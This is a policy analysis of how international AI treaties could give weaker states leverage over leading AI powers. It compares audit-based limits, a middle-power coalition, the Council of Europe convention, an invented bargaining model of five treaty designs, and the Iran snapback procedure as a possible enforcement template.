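The paper identifies one way a single state could gain leverage. If the limits could end only after governments had set up a global AI project, and a particular state had to take part, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. A weaker party that wanted strict limits could use this rule against a leading state that was impatient to end them, but only if the treaty named the weaker party as a required member, and governments would have more reason to name the United States or China.

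### Limits that depend on audits

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in 2025. Above a threshold of computing power, the treaty would require audits of developers' models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

The leaders' duties would depend on what the auditors found, so the weaker parties would not have to wait for a review or an expiry date. But they would need a say in the network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. China was not a member, and Kenya was the only developing country that was. Unless other governments joined or could appoint auditors, they would have to rely on institutes run mostly by rich countries, including the United States.

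### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers adopt limits and inspections like those in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft and press everyone else to do the same. The United States and China would not need to join at the start. The proposal does not borrow the articles that create the two-member council or set the terms of withdrawal.

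Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outside country continued dangerous research, members would impose sanctions and embargoes, and eventually isolate it completely from their economies. All members would impose the same penalties at the same time, so that none faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

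The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would just pass both tests. Until then, signatories would not have to antagonise a superpower or pay the cost of sanctions. The threshold addresses the reluctance to go first that makes a mass withdrawal from the NPT so unlikely.

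The weaker states' leverage would come from what a superpower would lose by staying out, and it would grow as more countries joined. The proposal's supporters hope that one superpower might eventually join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow. They acknowledge that a government close to building superintelligence might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory, so the plan depends on acting early.

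The published summary includes no term, review or exit rule, though a coalition of this kind would badly need them. In 1995 the United States dealt with the Non-Aligned Movement's members one at a time, and it could do the same with this coalition's members by offering them trade or protection. If India left a coalition that consisted only of India and the European Union, the remaining members would fall below both thresholds. The members would have to decide beforehand whether the sanctions would then stop. A long notice period would make sudden defections harder, but it might discourage governments from joining.

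### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. Signing alone does not oblige a government to carry out the convention, which takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

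The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done. The conference of the parties can discuss these reports and recommend changes, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. If the United States became a party, it could therefore block any amendment that imposed stricter duties.

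Any party, strong or weak, can leave the convention on about three months' notice without giving a reason. But the convention places few duties on the leading states that weaker parties could enforce. It sets no limits on the power of AI systems, excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Governments can also choose how to address the risks from private companies, which build the most capable systems. The United States would lose little if another party left, so it would make no concessions to a party that threatened to leave.

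## How the clauses would work in an AI treaty

A treaty that limited the leading states' AI systems would give weaker parties much more to enforce than the Council of Europe's convention does. Whether they could enforce it would depend on the default outcome. The treaty below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented to show how the bargaining changes with the design.

### An invented treaty

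Two leading states, roughly like the United States and China, agree to cap the size of their training runs, admit inspectors to all their large data centres and share the benefits of their systems. Sixty other states promise not to build frontier systems, meaning systems as capable as the leaders' best. Twelve of the sixty are suppliers, which make chips or chip-making equipment, host large data centres or control large markets. The other 48 do none of these things.

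The leaders receive two privileges in return. Their cap is higher than everyone else's, and the suppliers guarantee them equipment, sites and access to markets. Five years later, the leaders have kept to their caps but have admitted inspectors to only some data centres and shared no benefits. Each leader would lose 5 points by allowing full inspection and 15 by sharing benefits fully.

The table gives the value of each outcome in points. Points can be used to compare outcomes for the same party, but a leader's points can't be compared with a supplier's.

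| Outcome | Each leader | Each supplier | Each of the other 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty continues, with these duties still unkept | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Leaders lose their privileges, the rest continues | 80 | 45 | 42 |
| Treaty ends, but the leaders cap each other in a pact of two | 75 | 35 | 30 |
| Treaty ends and the leaders race | 40 | 20 | 10 |

On these figures, a leader values the other leader's restraint at 35, its own privileges at 20, and the promises of all sixty other states at 5. The suppliers gain a little if the privileges end, because they can then charge more or choose other customers.

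### What the leaders need from everyone else

Most of the sixty promises would be worth little to the leaders because most of the countries making them could not build a frontier system anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without requiring others to, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. The leaders would therefore want promises from the few countries that could catch up next. Such promises were worth more to the nuclear powers in 1968, when many more countries seemed able to build the bomb.

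Countries can also use advanced AI without building it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A state that promises not to build its own system therefore gives up less than one that renounces nuclear weapons, and threatening to withdraw that promise gives it less leverage.

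The leaders care much more about each other, and how much each fears a race depends on the gap between them. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American ones. It looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be up to nine months and names export controls as one cause.

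Other evidence suggests a closer race. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world soon after its release in July 2026, and quotes a researcher calling the gap "narrow and fragile". However, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. CAISI's comparison covers only released models, so it does not show how far ahead either country's unreleased systems are.

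A lead of seven or eight months might persuade an American government that it would win a race, and it would then fear the treaty lapsing less than China would. The table treats the two leading states alike for simplicity, but the one that is ahead would probably concede less.

The suppliers have more to withhold than the other 48. Besides ASML in the Netherlands and the chip factories in Taiwan, they might include the German company Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, and the South Korean companies that make most of the fast memory AI chips need. Neither leader could easily replace all of these suppliers within five years.

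But the suppliers would have a different kind of hold over each leader. American-led restrictions already keep the most advanced chips and chip-making machines from China, so the Netherlands cannot threaten to cut off those machines. It could offer to sell them under a treaty, which would give China something to lose. The United States does get the chips, so the suppliers could threaten to stop providing them. However, Washington could retaliate against any of these suppliers, because the Dutch company ASML gets its light sources from California, American companies make many of the other machines in a chip factory, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection.

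Hosting data centres probably gives a state less leverage. American companies have arranged to build large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for example, whose government could shut them down. But Finke cites a plan to build a very large data centre in 12 months, so a leader with enough chips and electricity might replace a lost site at home about as quickly. A large market such as the European Union could exclude a leader's AI services, but its own companies would lose access to them.

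All of these threats concern the future, because a lapse would not undo what a leader had already gained. When the Philippines refused to renew the agreement on American bases, the ships had to leave. But if an AI treaty lapsed, a leader would keep the models it had trained, the chips it had bought and anything it had learnt while other states held back, and those states could not recover the lost years. The leader would still need new supplies to stay ahead, though, because chips and models go out of date quickly.

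### Five designs

We assume that in every design, each leader would lose 3 points from the embarrassment of a public quarrel over broken promises. The last column shows the most that each leader would concede to avoid both the default outcome and the quarrel.

| Design | Default outcome | Who loses by it | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with reviews | Everything continues | Leaders, 3 each | 3 |
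| Single five-year term | Treaty ends | Everyone | 3 |
| Rolling five-year terms, green light | Treaty ends | Everyone | 9 |
| Rolling five-year terms, red light | Next term begins | Leaders, 3 each | About 4 |
| Split | Privileges end, the rest continues | Leaders, 23 each | 23 |

If the treaty is permanent but has review conferences, the weaker parties can complain at the reviews, and the leaders would accept a loss of up to 3 points to avoid the embarrassment. Full inspection would mean losing 5, so they would offer something smaller, such as a report or a promise to do better. The non-nuclear states have been in this position since 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely.

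If a treaty with **a single five-year term** expired and a race followed, each leader would lose 60 points, but each supplier would also lose 20 and each of the other states 30, so none of them wants the treaty to end. A few states could not block a successor either, since the leaders could sign one with whoever was willing. The leaders therefore don't have to offer more than the 3 points.

An expiry date could even help a leader that had pulled ahead. If it valued a race at 105 after five years, it would prefer a lapse to renewal on the old terms. To persuade it to stay, the suppliers would each concede up to 20 points and the other states up to 30. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* gives this as a reason rising states want sunset clauses.

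**Rolling terms with a green light.** Each new term needs 32 of the 62 parties in favour. The two leaders and the 48 other states have 50 votes, enough to continue the treaty even if every supplier voted against it. But if the leaders thought there was one chance in ten that 31 states would refuse, their expected loss from a race would be 6 points, and with the embarrassment they would concede up to 9. That would be enough for full inspection but not for benefit-sharing. If the leaders had a pact between themselves ready to replace the treaty, they would concede only about 5.5 points.

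This leverage comes from a real risk that the treaty will lapse. If the leaders conceded nothing and the risk stayed at one in ten at each renewal, the chance of a lapse over four renewals would be about one in three. The weaker parties would be risking an outcome they fear themselves.

Under **rolling terms with a red light**, the treaty continues unless 32 parties vote to end it. If the leaders see one chance in 50 of that, they would concede only 1.2 points more, which is still too little for full inspection. Over four votes, the chance of losing the treaty would be about 8 per cent. This design is much safer than the green light, but it gives hardly more leverage than a permanent treaty.

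Under the split design, the caps, inspections and promises not to build frontier systems are permanent, but the leaders' higher cap and guaranteed supplies expire every five years unless seven of the 12 suppliers agree to renew them. Each supplier gets 45 points if the suppliers refuse to renew and 40 if they renew on unchanged terms, so their threat to refuse is credible. Each leader would concede up to 23 points to avoid a refusal, which is enough to cover both full inspection and benefit-sharing.

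Limiting the vote to suppliers makes it harder for the leaders to get a majority. If all sixty states voted, the leaders would need 31 votes. The 48 states without supplies each gain only 2 points when the privileges end, so the leaders could win over 31 of them with small favours, much as the United States lobbied governments one at a time in 1995.

The split design could still fail in three ways. First, a leader could retaliate, and a tariff that left each supplier more than 5 points worse off would make the suppliers' threat no longer credible. Second, the suppliers could go on selling as before, and the leaders would then lose little except the guarantee. This is less likely with ASML's machines than with data-centre sites, which many countries can offer. Third, a leader could leave the treaty. In the table, staying without privileges is worth 80 to a leader, more than a pact of two (75)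 or a race (40). But if its lead had grown until a race was worth 95, it would leave when it lost its privileges, and it would concede only about 5 points to keep them, plus the 3 for embarrassment.

### Racing before the end date

The main objection to an expiry date, which Finke raises, is that developers in a leading state could use the treaty's last months to prepare for a race. Without breaking any cap, they could order chips, secure electricity, recruit researchers and plan training runs, then start them the day after the treaty ended.

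A leading state might prepare to race before the treaty expired even if it hoped for renewal, because it could not be sure that the other leading state did. Each would see the other preparing and take it as a sign of bad faith, which would make renewal less likely. If preparations take a year, a five-year treaty would restrain the leading states for only about four years, and a two-year treaty for about one. States with no AI industry would be in the worst position, since they would face the dangers of a race with no hope of winning it.

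The speed of AI progress makes it harder to choose the right interval between reviews. According to Epoch AI, the most capable models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that pace, they would gain 70 points between two five-yearly reviews, nearly nine times the gap of roughly eight points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A treaty would slow progress by capping training runs, but researchers could still find better methods. If a leading state broke a promise soon after one review, the next might come too late to matter.

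The parties could vote on renewal long before the treaty expires. If they decided in the third year whether to continue beyond the fifth, they would have two years to settle a dispute. The North American trade agreement leaves ten years between the vote and expiry, which has protected Canada and Mexico from a sudden lapse. But if a party refused in the third year, everyone would know that a race might begin in two years. Early votes help most when the parties disagree about terms, and much less when one leading state has already decided to race.

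Governments could also tie reviews to AI capability, for example by holding one whenever Epoch AI's index had risen 8 points since the last review. At the recent pace that would mean a review about every seven months, or less often if the caps worked. The parties would have to agree on the tests beforehand, because DeepSeek's model did much better on the tests the company chose than on CAISI's. Inspectors would also need to test unreleased models, or a leader could delay a review by keeping its best system secret. Even a well-timed review would give the weaker parties no more leverage unless a leader stood to lose something if the review failed.

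The most useful reply is to make the leaders carry out their duties before each renewal. They could pay for each year's benefit-sharing in advance, in five instalments of 3 points each. Suppliers would release the next year's equipment only after the leaders had paid and admitted the inspectors. If the treaty lapsed, the weaker parties would keep what they had received. The leaders could not escape a large unpaid duty the way some industrial countries did when their Kyoto Protocol limits expired. This would not work for the caps, because nobody can carry out next year's restraint in advance.

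The split design mostly avoids the race before expiry, since the caps have no end date. The leaders might still stockpile chips before a vote on their privileges, but suppliers could limit this by delivering equipment in small batches. ASML's machines also need regular maintenance and spare parts, which are harder to stockpile.

### How snapback worked against Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a default that even a permanent member of the Security Council could not veto. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. Under the "snapback" procedure, the sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The text of the Council's resolution, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the steps:

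1. Any state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint.
4. If it does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but this resolution would have continued the sanctions relief, so a veto could only help bring the sanctions back.

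Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, accusing Iran of holding more than 40 times the enriched uranium that the agreement allowed. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), the three countries had offered to extend the Council's resolution, and with it their right to use snapback, if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. That right would otherwise expire on 18 October, and Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month.

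On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. On 26 September, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned two days later.

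The threat led Iran to make a small concession before the Europeans carried it out. On 9 September, Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how to resume inspections. Davenport (2025) writes in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that the Europeans thought this insufficient because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. Iran then said it would suspend the arrangement once the sanctions returned.

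The Europeans' threat was credible because they had little to lose by restoring the sanctions. The United States had imposed its own comprehensive sanctions in 2018, and Iran complained that it had never received the trade it expected from Europe. For the same reason, Iran had less to lose from the return of the United Nations measures. It may also have doubted that concessions would be enough, since its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said France had failed to get American approval for a compromise.

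Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could make them harder to enforce. Both called the European move illegal. The returning resolutions provided for an expert panel to report violations, but the Council had to appoint the panel's members by consensus and never did, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The sanctions remain in force, and Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that France may help set up a monitoring team outside the Council.

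### Could it be turned on a leading state?

The Security Council could not use snapback in this form against the United States or China without their earlier consent. The procedure restored sanctions that the Council had already adopted. It has adopted none against either country, and each could veto a resolution imposing them. The Iran resolution also states that the agreement should not set a precedent for any other state, but governments could still copy the idea.

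An AI treaty could include a snapback that did not involve the Council. If inspectors reported that a leader had broken its promises or refused to let them in, the leader's guaranteed supplies would end after 30 days unless seven of the 12 suppliers voted to continue them. The leader would have no vote. It would face the same loss as in the split design, but within weeks of the breach instead of at the next renewal. The leader could stop the procedure by correcting the problem within the 30 days, as Iran could have done if the complaining state had agreed the matter was resolved.

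The dispute over the expert panel shows why the inspectors would have to be in place before any complaint. If the parties had to appoint them by consensus, a leading state could block the appointments and so prevent the report that would start the procedure. The treaty could instead keep the existing inspectors in office and funded until a majority of the parties chose replacements.

The treaty would also have to specify who could use snapback. Under the Iran agreement, any single participant could start the procedure. The United States tried to do so in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and most of the Council dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. In an AI treaty, a single-participant rule would let one leading state press a dependent ally to make a complaint against the other. Requiring a finding by the inspectors, or complaints from several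 suppliers, would make such abuse harder.

Ending a leader's supplies would be easier to enforce than sanctions in one respect, because the suppliers would only have to stop their own shipments and maintenance, whereas sanctions on Iran depend on banks and shipping companies in many countries. But a leader could respond by dropping its own limits. Iran said in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the agreement. If a leading AI state did the same, the other leader would probably follow, and the suppliers would have helped start the race the treaty was meant to prevent. They might therefore hesitate to vote against a leader that seemed ready to leave.

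Snapback would probably work better against China than against the United States. A treaty could let China buy advanced machines that it cannot buy now, and the suppliers could withdraw that access if China broke its promises. Gaining the access would also give China a reason to accept the clause. This advantage would shrink if China learnt to make equivalent machines itself.

The United States already has the chips, so it would be accepting a new risk. It might do so in return for something it could not get alone, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. Even then, Taiwan and South Korea would find it very hard to vote against the United States, which protects them. If those two and four of the other ten suppliers voted to keep supplying the United States, one more vote would be enough for supplies to continue.
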